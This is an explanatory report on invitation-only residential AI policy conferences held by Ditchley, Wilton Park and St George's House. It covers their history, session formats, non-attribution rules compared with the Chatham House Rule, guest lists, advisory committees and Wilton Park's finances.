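# Private residential conferences on AI policy: Ditchley, Wilton Park and similar hosts

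## What these conferences are and who hosts them

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, held a private conference on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security from 27 February to 1 March 2025 at Ditchley Park, its country house in Oxfordshire. The guests were leaders in national security and technology, most of them from the United States and Europe. The foundation's public summary, *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025*, is a single paragraph that names no one.

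A residential policy conference is an invitation-only meeting on a public question at which participants stay, eat and talk together for one to three days. A host, usually a foundation or a government agency, chooses the subject, issues the invitations and runs the meeting. On AI policy, the guests tend to be officials, company staff and researchers, who talk on the understanding that nobody will quote them by name. Hosts and participants often credit these meetings with changing policy, though most of the evidence comes from them.

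Ditchley classed its 2025 conference as "hybrid", which normally means that some people joined by video, so "residential" may describe only those who came to the house.

### Summits, workshops, advisory bodies and track two

Residential policy conferences differ most clearly from intergovernmental summits, where delegates can commit their governments. The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and later moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At Bletchley, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), representatives of 28 governments and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven of those present, including the EU, also reached a non-binding agreement with eight AI companies to let regulators review products before release. A residential policy conference cannot produce such texts, because nobody attends with the authority to agree to them. In its programme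 for the 2025 meeting, the Ditchley Foundation told participants that they came in their personal capacities, "not as spokespeople for any country or institution", so officials could endorse ideas without committing their ministries.

Private conferences differ from official meetings in the authority of the people attending, and an event's title is a poor guide to which kind it is. In November 2026 Ditchley held a "summit" on higher education that was an ordinary residential meeting, and Wilton Park, the other main British host, lists the Fifth ASEAN-UK Senior Officials' Meeting of March 2026 among its policy events.

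The public record of an academic workshop can identify who spoke on each topic. *The Frontiers of Machine Learning* (National Academy of Sciences, 2018) includes the agenda of a British-American scientific forum held in 2017, which lists Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin on AI and life in 2030 and Cynthia Rudin of Duke University on predicting reoffending. An outsider can match each talk to its speaker and check the research behind it. After a residential policy conference, an outsider may learn which arguments came up but not who made them, and so cannot judge how much a speaker knew or stood to gain.

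A government sets up a formal advisory body, gives it a mandate, appoints its members and asks for their advice. Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, has sat on several. According to the participant biographies for St George's House's *AI & Defence* (2025), he was vice chair of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which drew up the EU's ethical approach to AI, and is a member of the Irish government's AI Advisory Council. Guests at a residential conference are not appointed as advisers, even when a ministry is the meeting's partner, meaning an organisation that commissions the meeting, pays for it or helps to design it.

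O'Sullivan's biography also mentions work in "Track II diplomacy". A track two dialogue consists of unofficial talks between people from different countries who are close to their governments but do not speak for them. A residential conference can also be a track two dialogue, since "residential" refers only to the form of the meeting. Wilton Park uses the term "track two" for its UK-Korea High Level Forum of December 2025, which brought together senior figures from business, parliament, the media and universities in the two countries. A residential conference whose guests all come from one country would not qualify, however senior they were.

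### Ditchley

Sir David Wills, a British philanthropist, founded the Ditchley Foundation in 1958 to promote discussion between Britain and the United States. It is a private charity that depends on donors. In an appeal attached to its *Ditchley Director James Arroyo speaks at OxGen AI Summit 2025* (2025), the foundation asks for support from people and organisations that share its mission "to sustain peace, freedom and the rule of law".

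The Ditchley Foundation holds few meetings. It lists ten conferences for 2023, only one of them about AI, and William Burns, then director of the CIA, gave its annual lecture that July. The other conferences covered subjects such as Germany, the war in Ukraine, African business and the economies of the Indo-Pacific, so the programme had by then spread well beyond British-American relations.

The Ditchley Foundation hosted at least three of these conferences in 2026. *AI and work* was meant to draw lessons for the wider economy from national security, defence and science, where AI is already changing jobs. *Digital sovereignty for middle powers in an age of AI* was about how countries other than the United States and China can rely on AI and cloud services that they do not control. The *Ditchley-Lumina Summit*, in November, was about higher education. The organisers planned the conference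 on work as a successor to the 2025 one on national security, and the conference on sovereignty as the start of a new programme.

The older purpose still shows in how Ditchley frames AI. In its case for the 2025 conference, the Ditchley Foundation argued that the ability of allied democracies to coordinate would matter as much as their technology. The 2026 conferences on work and on sovereignty also address democracies. Ditchley's interest in AI is largely an interest in alliances, so its conferences are not neutral ground between, say, American and Chinese views.

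### Wilton Park

Heinz Koeppler founded Wilton Park on 12 January 1946. Wilton Park describes its first task as helping to educate German prisoners of war and rebuild democratic institutions in Germany. Murphy (2026) writes in *Conference to mark the 80th anniversary of Wilton Park* that the prisoners discussed their country's future with leading British intellectuals. The name comes from an estate near Beaconsfield in Buckinghamshire, where more than 4,000 Germans had attended classes by mid-1948. The centre kept the name when it moved in 1951 to Wiston House, a sixteenth-century manor in West Sussex, and it became a forum for international affairs and conflict resolution.

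Wilton Park has been an executive agency since 1991 and is now part of the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), Britain's foreign ministry. An executive agency has its own chief executive, budget and published accounts, but it is legally part of its government department. FCDO's *Wilton Park Executive Agency framework document 2025* (2025) sets out the agency's responsibilities, finances and accountability to the ministry. Ditchley has no comparable arrangement.

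Wilton Park is an agency of the UK foreign ministry, the FCDO, but its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes it as "operating within government while maintaining independence". The UK government's *HM Government response to the Public Body Review of Wilton Park 2023* describes the agency's discreet dialogues as a "vital challenge function" for the plans of the FCDO and other departments. Wilton Park's *WP 2030 strategy executive summary 2026* (2026) likewise says the agency wants to be a trusted source of challenge and expertise for the ministry, and to have influence in "shaping emerging norms". The annual report also commits the agency to a programme in line with the Foreign Secretary's priorities, so its independence seems to lie more in how a discussion runs than in the choice of what to discuss. All of these descriptions come from the agency or from the government that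 owns it.

Wilton Park works on a much larger scale than Ditchley. In the year to March 2026 it held 65 policy events for 3,239 participants from 151 countries, an average of 50 people at each. According to its performance summary, 46 of the events were at Wiston House, 12 overseas and 7 elsewhere in Britain, although a table of targets in the same report gives 49 for Wiston House. Some were smaller round-table meetings rather than residential conferences. Wilton Park had aimed to hold two events online but held none, because, it says, its partners consistently preferred to meet in person.

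Wilton Park's events have gradually become fewer, from 76 in 2022/23, seven of them virtual, to 59 on the 2025/26 schedule. *An Independent Review of Wilton Park* (2023) put its 2022/23 staff at about 79 full-time equivalents and its operating expenditure at £8.37 million. AI is a small part of the programme, and none of the 2025/26 event titles contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The clearest example of an AI meeting on that schedule is a June 2025 event on technologies relevant to weapons of mass destruction, which examined how governments might use AI to counter such threats.

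The agency may soon have to move. Its lease on Wiston House, which is privately owned, ends in March 2027. The government's response to the 2023 review mentioned renewal as an open question, and Wilton Park and the FCDO have since compared possible sites for security, cost and practicality. The annual report of June 2026 promised a decision and a transition plan before the lease ends but named no site, and no announcement appears to have followed by early December 2026. The accounts now list the provision for dilapidations, the cost of returning a rented building in the agreed condition, as a liability due within the year.

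### St George's House

St George's House stands in the grounds of Windsor Castle. Prince Philip and Robin Woods, then Dean of Windsor, founded it in 1966 so that people from business, government, the Church and wider society could discuss contemporary problems. It hosts about 60 events a year and calls its residential meetings "consultations". Two have dealt with AI, in October 2023 and October 2025. Its report on the 2023 consultation, *AI – Threats and Opportunities* (2024), lists 34 people, including the rapporteur appointed to record and summarise the discussion.

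That consultation deliberately left existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, out of its framework for discussion. On the same two days, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, a group of AI scientists met at Ditchley Park for the International Dialogue on AI Safety. This overlap is a reason not to treat country-house meetings on AI as a single conversation.

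The scientists' dialogue also shows that a conference's venue may not be its host. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, places the dialogue at Ditchley Park, but Ditchley does not list it among its own 2023 events. Similarly, Wiston House takes commercial bookings that are not part of Wilton Park's policy programme, including 11 in 2025/26.

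### Meetings on AI, 2019 to 2026

The list below gives the main meetings on AI at the three hosts' houses. It is partial, and a complete list for Wilton Park is hardly possible because the agency withholds the titles of some closed events when the subject or guests are sensitive.

- 7–9 February, probably 2019: Ditchley Foundation's *Intersection of machine learning and genetic engineering*
- 23–25 February 2023: Ditchley Foundation's *AI and creative destruction*
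- 18–20 October 2023: International Dialogue on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park
- 19–20 October 2023: St George's House's *AI – Threats and Opportunities*
- 22–24 February 2024: Ditchley Foundation's *Impact of AI on work and education*
- 27 February–1 March 2025: Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025*
- June 2025: Wilton Park's *The good, the bad and the actionable*
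- 13–14 October 2025: St George's House's *AI & Defence*
- 23–25 February 2026: Wilton Park's *Technology and innovation*
- 26–28 February 2026: Ditchley Foundation's *AI and work*
- 18–21 March 2026: Ditchley Foundation's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers in an age of AI*
- April 2026: Wilton Park's *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence*
- 4–6 November 2026: Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley-Lumina Summit*

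Ditchley's notice of the meeting on genetic engineering gives no year, so 2019 is inferred from the date of a picture file. Ditchley's event page dates the February 2023 conference to 23–25 February, but its annual list gives 23–24 February. Wilton Park's meeting in late February 2026 covered British-American cooperation in general, with AI as one of several subjects. Judging by its date and theme, it is probably the event listed in the annual schedule as *America 250*.

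Two other events fall outside the list. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley Science and Technology Group Discussion, Spring 2026* covered the direction of AI and featured Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and AI investor. It lasted one day, 14 April, with no sign of an overnight stay. Wilton Park also worked with Google on a meeting about AI in the governments of emerging economies. *Seizing AI's public sector opportunity through collaboration*, the rapporteur's report (Persons, 2026), is dated September 2026, but that does not establish when the meeting took place.

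## How a conference runs and what participants may repeat

Ditchley's conference on AI and national security was scheduled to run from lunch on Thursday 27 February 2025 until after breakfast on Saturday. The Ditchley Foundation planned seven formal sessions and an online briefing for people who had not attended. Its published programme lists the session subjects and coffee break times, but no speakers' names.

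| Session | Planned time | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing: the state of AI | Thursday, 14.00–15.30 | 90 |
| Plenary I: threats and opportunities for national security | Thursday, 16.00–17.30 | 90 |
| Plenary II: building resilient AI capabilities | Thursday, 18.00–19.30 | 90 |
| Three working groups, first meeting | Friday, 9.00–10.30 | 90 |
| Three working groups, second meeting | Friday, 11.30–12.30 | 60 |
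| Plenary III: reports from the working groups | Friday, 14.00–15.45 | 105 |
| Plenary IV: the rapporteur's summing-up | Friday, 16.20–17.00 | 40 |

That makes 565 minutes, or nearly nine and a half hours, of formal discussion.

### From the briefing to the summing-up

The opening briefing covered what AI could already do and what was coming next. A year earlier, the programme for the Ditchley Foundation's *Transforming democracy* (2024), a conference on how democratic states could use AI, said its briefing should create "a shared level of technical understanding" for later discussions. A diplomat and an engineer cannot usefully argue about deterrence if one of them is a year out of date on the technology. The briefing also gives its speakers unusual influence, because everyone else may spend the next day reasoning from the capabilities and dates they presented.

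Everyone sits together in the library for the two plenaries that follow. The director introduces the speakers, who make opening remarks, and anyone else who wants to talk raises a nameplate. These sessions seem designed to bring out the main disagreements before the guests split up, but they leave little time to pursue any of them. If 40 people attend, about as many as fit round the main table at Wiston House, an equal share of a 90-minute plenary is two minutes and 15 seconds each. If the opening remarks take half an hour, the share falls to 90 seconds. In practice, some people will speak for five minutes and others won't speak.

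On Friday morning the guests split into three working groups, which met simultaneously in separate rooms. One discussed AI capabilities and the infrastructure behind them, another defence, deterrence, arms control and ethics, and the third the resilience and cohesion of society. Each group met twice. With 13 or 14 people in a group, the two meetings allow about 11 minutes per person, while Thursday's three sessions together allow less than seven. The working groups therefore give participants time to make an argument, hear the reply and answer it, but each person hears only a third of that morning's discussion.

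The reports back after lunch are meant to make up for this. Each group had half an hour, in which its chair and rapporteur gave the main points "as they see them" and other members could then add to these. Someone who spent the morning on arms control therefore learned about the infrastructure discussion mainly from what that group's chair and rapporteur chose to report.

In the last plenary, the conference rapporteur had to reflect on the whole event, identify disagreements, and pick out any conclusions or recommendations. Participants could then make brief final remarks before the director closed the meeting. The programme allotted 40 minutes for all of this and included no session for drafting a text or voting on one. A "conclusion" of such a conference is the rapporteur's view of what the discussion arrived at, which participants may well share but have not formally endorsed.

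The online briefing began half an hour later. An invited audience from what Ditchley calls its wider community joined by Zoom for an hour to hear the main findings and ask questions. Such a briefing can give people outside the house the substance of a conference on the same day, well before any conference note appears. Ditchley's confidentiality rule applied to this audience too.

Ditchley's programme describes the 2025 conference as largely in-person, and Ditchley planned to use video only for invited speakers at the wrap-up session. In January 2024, speakers in the Americas joined the opening briefing and the first two plenaries remotely. The two programmes otherwise follow the same order, and the formal sessions in each add up to 565 minutes, so Ditchley seems to be working from a template.

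### Between the sessions

Meals, drinks and breaks took up more of the February 2025 programme than the formal sessions did. They totalled 11 hours and 40 minutes from Thursday's lunch to the first car back to the hotel on Friday night. The longest daytime break, 55 minutes between the two working-group meetings, was for coffee and a walk in the grounds. Friday's dinner was black tie. On Saturday the house stayed open until 11.30 for anyone who wanted to take another walk or finish a conversation.

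Ditchley partly plans this time by displaying a seating plan before each dinner. Some guests slept at a nearby hotel, The Bell, rather than in the house. The last car to the hotel left at 22.45 on Thursday and 23.00 on Friday.

Hosts make large claims for the residential format. In *Clarity in a time of change*, a newsletter to Wilton Park's followers, chief executive Cargill credits the residential model with "an unusual degree of group formation" and a lasting commitment to act together. He says the agency's monitoring supports the model, but the newsletter contains no figures. Two people who clashed in a plenary may well understand each other better after dinner. Whether they then do anything differently at work is much harder to establish, and can't be judged from a conference timetable.

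### How Wilton Park's format differs

Wilton Park conferences have shorter speeches and rather more people. According to Wilton Park's guide for prospective partners, a day usually has no more than four 90-minute sessions, with two or three speakers per session, each speaking for at most ten minutes. That leaves about an hour for discussion, or 72 seconds per person if shared equally at an average-sized event of 50. The conference table seats only 38 to 40, so about ten people would have to sit round the edge of the room. The agency breaks up the plenaries with working groups, discussions over dinner and "world café" sessions, in which small groups move between tables.

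In its *Event format and guidelines*, Wilton Park asks speakers to open with something short and "provocative" rather than repeat official policy or give an academic lecture. It discourages slides and limits anyone who insists on them to ten. It also asks participants to talk from their own experience and leave their institutions' positions aside.

A programme director normally chairs every session at Wilton Park, and the price a partner pays covers chairing, rooms and meals. Wilton Park sometimes hires outside directors. According to an official procurement notice, it agreed to pay a firm £15,000, excluding VAT, for an associate programme director from 1 to 3 October 2025. The fee probably covered some facilitation, given what programme directors do. At Ditchley, the foundation's own director opens the plenaries, and each working group has its own chair.

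Most Wilton Park conferences last two or three days, much like Ditchley's. Like Ditchley, Wilton Park credits its secluded setting with making discreet discussion possible. None of its 2025/26 events was virtual.

### The Ditchley Rule

Ditchley printed its confidentiality rule at the top of the February 2025 programme. Participants attend in a personal capacity, and their contributions are "unattributable" and made "in strict confidence". The same applies to exchanges outside the formal sessions. Participants may afterwards draw on the substance of what they heard, but they may not "under any circumstances" reveal to non-participants who said it. Ditchley also promised to follow the rule in any conference note and not to record the discussions.

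Under the Ditchley Rule, participants may repeat what they hear to a colleague, use it in a speech or base a policy paper on it, as long as they do not attribute it in a way that identifies the speaker. The phrase "in strict confidence" can mislead, because it ordinarily means that the listener should keep what was said to themselves.

The wording also varies slightly. On its public page for the same conference, the Ditchley Foundation told participants not to disclose who had said something, without limiting the ban to disclosure to outsiders. Read literally, this would stop participants from telling someone in another working group who had made a good point that morning. Nobody is likely to read it that way, but the version in the programme is more workable.

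### Chatham House's rule and Wilton Park's protocol

The Chatham House Rule, which many people assume governs every private policy meeting, dates from 1927 and takes its name from the London institute that devised it, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs. Chatham House's official wording lets participants use what they learn, but they may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of a speaker or of "any other participant". An earlier version, still in use in 2001, also barred participants from mentioning that they had received the information at the meeting (Chatham House 2001).

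The Chatham House Rule differs from the Ditchley Rule mainly in protecting "any other participant" as well as the speaker. The Ditchley Rule forbids participants to reveal who made a remark, but its text does not stop them from saying who was there. Under the Chatham House Rule, they may not name the other people in the room, even those who never spoke, or give their affiliations, so "someone from one of the big AI laboratories" is safer than the name of the laboratory.

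Chatham House applies its own rule with some flexibility. The Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), a copy of the institute's guidance made for the trade body's annual conference, tells organisers to consider the spirit of the rule. They may name speakers when they publicise a meeting, because the rule is chiefly about what people pass on afterwards. The guest list, however, should not be circulated beyond the participants. Publishing it therefore goes against the institute's advice on the Chatham House Rule, but does not break the Ditchley Rule as written.

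Under Wilton Park's own protocol, nobody may quote a participant, or reveal a participant's identity or affiliation "either directly or indirectly", without that person's express permission. If a speaker chooses to go on the record, the chair announces this at the start of the session, and the discussion afterwards is again unattributable. Participants may post their impressions online between sessions, but not from inside the room, and they should not share the official group photograph, which could reveal who attended.

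| | Ditchley Rule | Chatham House Rule | Wilton Park's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the substance | Allowed | Allowed | Implied: participants may share "impressions and ideas" |
| Saying who made a remark | Forbidden | Forbidden | Only with that person's permission |
| Saying who else attended | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Only with that person's permission |
| Talk outside the sessions | Covered expressly | Not mentioned | Not mentioned expressly |
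| Recording | Ditchley does not record the discussions | Not mentioned | No audio without agreement in advance; participants need permission |

Wilton Park's rule is the strictest about clues to a source and the only one with an exception for consent. Ditchley's is the clearest about how the rule applies at dinner. For most purposes, the three rules have the same effect. A participant who repeats only ideas and gives no hint of their source will break none of them.

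None of the three is a law, and Ditchley's wording mentions no penalty. Under Chatham House's *Code of conduct*, a member who breaks the rule at one of the institute's own meetings can lose their membership, and a non-member may not be welcome back, but the institute takes no responsibility for breaches elsewhere. At a country house, the real sanction is probably that the host stops inviting the offender, which will deter people who hope to return more than those who don't.

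### "Off the record" and closed events

Under the Ditchley Rule, a journalist among the guests could publish every argument from the conference the next morning, without the names. People often describe these conferences as "off the record", but in journalism that term usually means that the reporter agrees not to publish what a source says. Chatham House defines it the same way and keeps it for meetings at which its own rule would not be strict enough. The Ditchley Rule is closer to talking "on background", which usually means that reporters may print what a source tells them but must not name the source. However, a reporter normally makes that agreement with one person, while a conference rule binds everyone in the house.

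Wilton Park added to the confusion in an earlier version of its rules, *Event format*, by calling all sessions "off the record" while forbidding only quoting and identifying people. In the current version, it uses the more accurate term "non-attributable". It has also dropped an explicit promise not to share participant lists beyond the people attending. This may be just tidying, since the general ban on revealing identities remains, but the old promise was a clearer safeguard.

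Wilton Park also holds closed events, whose titles and details it withholds. They account for the gap between the 65 policy events it held in 2025/26 and the 59 titles on its schedule. One of its reasons for closing an event is that it was by invitation only, but so are ordinary residential policy conferences. Outsiders know that an ordinary conference discussed, say, AI and weapons, though not who said what, whereas they would not know that a closed event had discussed the subject at all. Any of the six unlisted events could have been about AI.

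### Hard cases

A published guest list can help reveal who said something, even if nobody has openly broken the rule against identifying speakers. Suppose a conference lists 40 participants, eight of them officials. If a participant later tells a friend that "an official" doubted a government's plans for buying AI systems, the friend can narrow the 40 names to eight. If the participant adds that the official was American and worked on procurement, only one name may be left. St George's House's report on its 2023 consultation includes a guest list.

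The Ditchley Rule forbids revealing the speaker but does not mention clues to the speaker's identity. Wilton Park bans indirect identification, and Chatham House's guidance rules out identifying a speaker even implicitly. The safest reading of the Ditchley Rule is that it covers clues too, because a clue that fits only one participant reveals who spoke. Before describing a speaker, a participant should check how many people on the participant list fit the description, and leave out the job or nationality if only one or two do. Outsiders who try to work out who spoke from such clues should be wary of their results. Guests speak for themselves, so the person whose employer is known for a view may not be the one who put it forward.

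An official who briefs a minister after a conference may report that several participants expected a certain kind of cyberattack within a year. Under the Ditchley Rule, the official may not say who they were, because the minister was not there. This is awkward because a good minister will first ask who made the forecast. A forecast from someone who runs the relevant tests deserves more weight than the same forecast from someone selling a defence against the attack. A vague label such as "people with technical knowledge" helps a little, but in a small meeting a more exact one would identify the speaker. The official can ask the speaker afterwards for an attributable briefing, which is perhaps the main way these contacts are useful.

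Notes that officials take at a conference fall under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone ask for information that public authorities hold. A ministry may refuse a request under one of the Act's exemptions, but a host's private rule does not take the notes outside the Act. Wilton Park is itself a public authority. In its *Event Funding Agreement* (2024) with the environment department, Defra, the department accepts that Wilton Park may have to disclose information without asking it first. Wilton Park decides whether an exemption applies. The agreement also allows the two bodies to share the names, jobs and employers of people who attend or express an interest, so a partner can learn who attended without being there. Ditchley is a private charity and therefore outside the Act, but the Act still covers notes that officials take home from its conferences.

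The Ditchley Rule seems to favour a company employee who hears about a rival's plans. Suppose a participant from one AI company mentions that it will delay a model or build a data centre in a particular country. Under the rule, a competitor who hears this may use the information and tell colleagues that "one company" is planning a delay. There are so few leading AI companies that the colleagues may easily guess which one it is. Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about their commercial plans, whoever hosts the meeting, and Chatham House warns in its code that its own rule is not designed to conflict with such law. The speaker must also keep any secrets the employment contract covers. A prudent employee will therefore say less about plans than the rule appears to encourage, and a host should not expect much commercial news from participants whose competitors are present.

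The most serious case arises when a researcher learns at dinner that an unreleased model has a dangerous capability, such as giving useful help with making a weapon. The Ditchley Rule covers the dinner, so the researcher may not say who disclosed this. But the rule does not stop the researcher from describing the capability publicly, even in detail that would help someone misuse it.

The rule also makes it difficult for a researcher to give a responsible warning about a model. Naming the model identifies the company, and if only one guest works there, it also identifies the speaker. If the researcher leaves the model out, no regulator can check the warning. Under Wilton Park's protocol, the researcher could ask the speaker for permission to disclose more. Ditchley's text has no such exception, though it would be absurd to object if the speaker agreed, and the speaker could always report the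 matter directly. If the speaker refuses and the danger looks grave, the researcher has to choose between following the rule and giving the warning. Neither host's published wording makes an exception for risks to life, a gap worth filling because participants could really hear of such risks at a conference on AI. Hosts could decide in advance whom a worried participant should tell.

### Does non-attribution make people candid?

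The case for all these rules is that people speak more freely when nobody will quote them. Chatham House says its rule is for people who might otherwise hold back because others associate them with an employer, a party or a government. In the *Annual review 2025/26* (2026), Chatham House's director calls the rule "an invaluable tool" for bringing people together to talk freely. This reasoning is plausible, since an official who doubts the government's AI strategy has good reason not to say so on the record.

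But the rule hides speakers' identities only from people outside the conference. At a conference on AI policy, the other participants may include a regulator, a rival, a possible employer and someone who decides on research grants. For many guests, these are the people whose opinion matters most. A junior researcher who worries about offending a large company gains little from anonymity in the press. Officials who speak in a personal capacity still face this problem, since their colleagues will remember who said what.

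Wilton Park's surveys are decent evidence that most respondents liked the tone of the discussion, but hardly any evidence about the effect of the non-attribution rule. In 2025/26, 89% of respondents agreed that their event had "fostered intimate, frank and open exchanges", up from 84% the year before. The agency surveyed 51 of its 65 events, with an average response rate of 62%. Non-attribution is the standard at all its events, so there is no group of similar people discussing similar subjects on the record to compare with these respondents. The five-point rise cannot show the rule's effect either, because sessions were unattributable in both years.

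The question is also imprecise. It gives respondents a single answer for intimacy and frankness, so someone who found the event intimate but not especially frank cannot record the difference. A respondent can also truthfully report a frank exchange between two other people despite having kept quiet about the one thing that mattered. Even if the exchanges were unusually open, the cause could be the dinners, the skill of the chair or the choice of guests, since the conference combines all of these with the rule.

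If nobody can quote a speaker, nobody outside the conference can hold that speaker to a forecast, a drawback the survey does not cover. A company's policy adviser can tell 40 influential people that a regulation would be ruinous, and if it turns out to be harmless, there is no public record of the prediction. Some of what seems like candour may be ordinary lobbying in an informal tone.

A better test would be fairly easy to run. Wilton Park could ask participants whether they said anything at the event that they would not have said in public, and whether they held anything back because of who was in the room. Chatham House holds most of its meetings on the record and only a small proportion under the rule, so it could put the same questions to similar guests after both kinds of meeting and compare the answers, which the 89% figure does not allow.

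## Who is invited and who pays

### How the hosts choose their guests

Ditchley's staff choose guests with advice from a Programme Committee of 16 people, one of whom runs policy work at a leading AI company. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Programme Committee* page, the committee meets three times a year to discuss future conferences, and it helps select chairs and identify "candidate invitees". The committee is only advisory, according to the foundation's *Our Governance* page, so its members can suggest guests but not invite them.

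One committee member, Owen Larter, works for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to the Ditchley Foundation's profile *Owen Larter*, his job includes shaping AI regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. He is also on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI laboratories. Two other committee members have ties to the industry. Marc Warner runs Faculty, a British AI company, and Matt Warman, a former digital minister, is on the board of UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses. The rest include an MP, a civil servant, two diplomats, two academics and a newspaper columnist.

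The industry members of Ditchley's programme committee are fairly new. In 2024 the Ditchley Foundation's *Programme Committee* page listed 12 people, none from an AI company. Two were directors at the Foreign Office, and one of them, Kate White, also served on Wilton Park's board until December 2025. The current committee has no one from the Foreign Office.

No public record shows which guests Larter or anyone else suggested, and he may well have suggested critics of his own company. A seat still gives him early knowledge of Ditchley's plans and a chance to change them. Suggesting who chairs a working group may matter more than suggesting a guest, because the chair helps decide which of the group's points everyone else hears.

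Ditchley's American and Canadian affiliates also recruit participants from their countries and sponsor their travel. Ditchley's staff look for new people and often try them out first in small working-group discussions, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024*. The foundation was then developing software to help choose the best mix of participants.

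At Wilton Park, a policy team designs each event with the partner and is responsible for making sure "the right people" attend. The agency aims for equal numbers of men and women, and in 2025/26 women made up 43% of participants. Its annual report contains no rule for settling disagreements between Wilton Park and a paying partner about a guest.

Wilton Park also has an Advisory Council, which advises on the programme's direction and supplies contacts and ideas for raising revenue. Gail Kent, a director of global affairs and public policy at Google, is a member, so Google has policy staff on the advisory bodies of both main hosts. Google has also been a partner in a Wilton Park meeting on AI, though there is no evidence that Kent arranged it.

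St George's House seems to rely heavily on people it already knows. Andrew Bailey, a consultant and one of its leadership fellows, attended both of its AI consultations, according to the biographies in its *AI & Defence* (2025). So did the venture investor Daniel Freeman and the computer scientist Barry O'Sullivan. The 2023 guests also included a colleague from Bailey's firm and two people from Cumberland Lodge, a nearby educational charity. This pattern would fit a host asking its friends for names, but people who care about AI may also accept every invitation on the subject.

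### Ditchley's guests in February 2023

The Ditchley Foundation published a guest list of 41 names with its note on the February 2023 conference, *AI and creative destruction*. The table sorts them by the first job given for each person.

| Group | Guests | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 11 | Seven staff or visiting scholars and four postgraduate students |
| AI and other technology companies | 10 | Microsoft (two), Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, Faculty, Meta, NAVER, Stability AI |
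| British government and politics | 7 | Three officials, a special adviser, an MP, a Labour Party adviser and a former government adviser |
| Investors | 5 | Including Ian Hogarth of Plural and Matt Clifford of Entrepreneur First, who both later took government posts on AI |
| Non-profit and international bodies | 4 | The Future Society, Partnership on AI, World Economic Forum, and Tim Berners-Lee of the World Wide Web Consortium |
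| Media | 2 | *The Economist* and the newsletter *Exponential View* |
| Other business | 2 | An education company and a futurist who advised John Deere |

Some of these choices are debatable. Alex Creswell counts as an academic because his university posts come first, but he also ran public policy at the chip company Graphcore. If he moves to the company row, companies and investors account for 16 of the 41 guests, or 39%. "Civil society" is a loose label for the four people in the non-profit row, since technology companies helped found Partnership on AI and large companies pay for much of the World Economic Forum.

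Four guests worked for governments at the time, all for the British one, and ten worked for companies. This mix fits a meeting meant to teach officials, but it also made an official at dinner much more likely to sit beside someone with a commercial interest than beside another official.

The guests were mostly British. Sixteen names appear under the United Kingdom and another seven under a joint heading such as "UK/USA". Five are under the United States, four under Canada, and one each under Australia, Belgium, Japan, South Korea and South Africa. The other four have no country listed, though one of them worked in the Cabinet Office. The headings do not always show where people worked, since the guest under South Africa was a doctoral student at Oxford.

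Nobody on the list came from OpenAI, although the success of its chatbot, ChatGPT, prompted much of the discussion. Two guests came from Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. The list included nobody from a Chinese company, university or ministry. It also had no trade unionists, consumer advocates or representatives of artists, although the guests discussed jobs, misinformation and copyright. Some of those missing, including OpenAI, may have been invited and declined.

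Ditchley does not generally exclude Chinese guests. The scientists' dialogue held at its house in October 2023, which Ditchley "convened" according to its accounts, included experts from the United States and China.

### Guests at the other hosts

None of the 35 people on the participant list for St George's House's October 2023 consultation appears on Ditchley's list from eight months earlier, though Faculty and Microsoft sent people to both meetings. The report St George's House published afterwards has one fewer participant than its list.

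Eight of the Windsor guests were academics, three worked in central government and five came from councils or organisations that serve them. The councils' presence is the most striking difference from Ditchley. An IT director from Worcestershire is likely to know what happens when a public body buys an AI system and has to make it work, which the founder of an AI laboratory may never have seen. But the consultation had nobody from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI, so its guests were less able to predict what the most advanced models would do next.

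Two years later, St George's House invited arms and defence technology companies, including Anduril, Saab and Thales, to its consultation on AI and defence. Guests also came from the Ministry of Defence, the Foreign Office and the Tony Blair Institute.

Wilton Park's figures cover its whole programme, of which AI events are a small part. In 2025/26, 38% of participants came from governments: 25% from foreign ministries, 9% from other ministries, and 4% from defence ministries and armed forces. Universities and research institutes supplied 16%, business 10% and non-governmental organisations 8%. The agency had no sector recorded for another 14%. At Ditchley's 2023 conference, 17 of the 41 guests (41%) came from business, including investors. Wilton Park's AI events may also draw a larger share from business than its programme as a whole, because the companies know the most about the subject.

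### Wilton Park's money

Wilton Park had an income of £9.0 million in 2025/26, 3% less than the year before. It reports that the Foreign Office (FCDO) provided 53% of its "discretionary" income, up from 44%. That figure excludes a core grant and money from the aid budget, both of which the ministry allocates directly to Wilton Park. With those included, the ministry's share was 62%, up from 56%.

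| Source of income | 2024/25 (£000) | 2025/26 (£000) |
|---|---|---|
| FCDO Priorities Fund | – | 1,771 |
| Other FCDO payments for events | 3,215 | 1,868 |
| FCDO commercial bookings | 68 | 288 |
| Aid budget, through the FCDO | 1,400 | 1,155 |
| FCDO core grant | 500 | 500 |
| **All FCDO money** | **5,183** | **5,582** |
| Other partners and customers | 3,960 | 3,061 |
| Global Impact Group fees | 45 | 195 |
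| Other commercial income | 136 | 167 |
| **Total** | **9,324** | **9,005** |

The Priorities Fund, which began that year, lets Foreign Office departments and embassies apply for a centrally funded conference on one of the Foreign Secretary's priorities. It supported 27 of the year's 65 policy events. Most of the money seems to have replaced existing Foreign Office spending at Wilton Park, because the Foreign Office's other payments for events fell by £1.35 million while the fund brought in £1.77 million. The Foreign Office has promised £1.95 million a year for the next three years.

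In 2025/26, 24% of Wilton Park's income came from non-government sources, against a target of 35%. The agency blames the shortfall on the Priorities Fund, which brought its programme closer to the ministry's priorities. It now wants to use the fund more and also raise more from companies and foundations, which may be possible even though the two aims conflicted that year.

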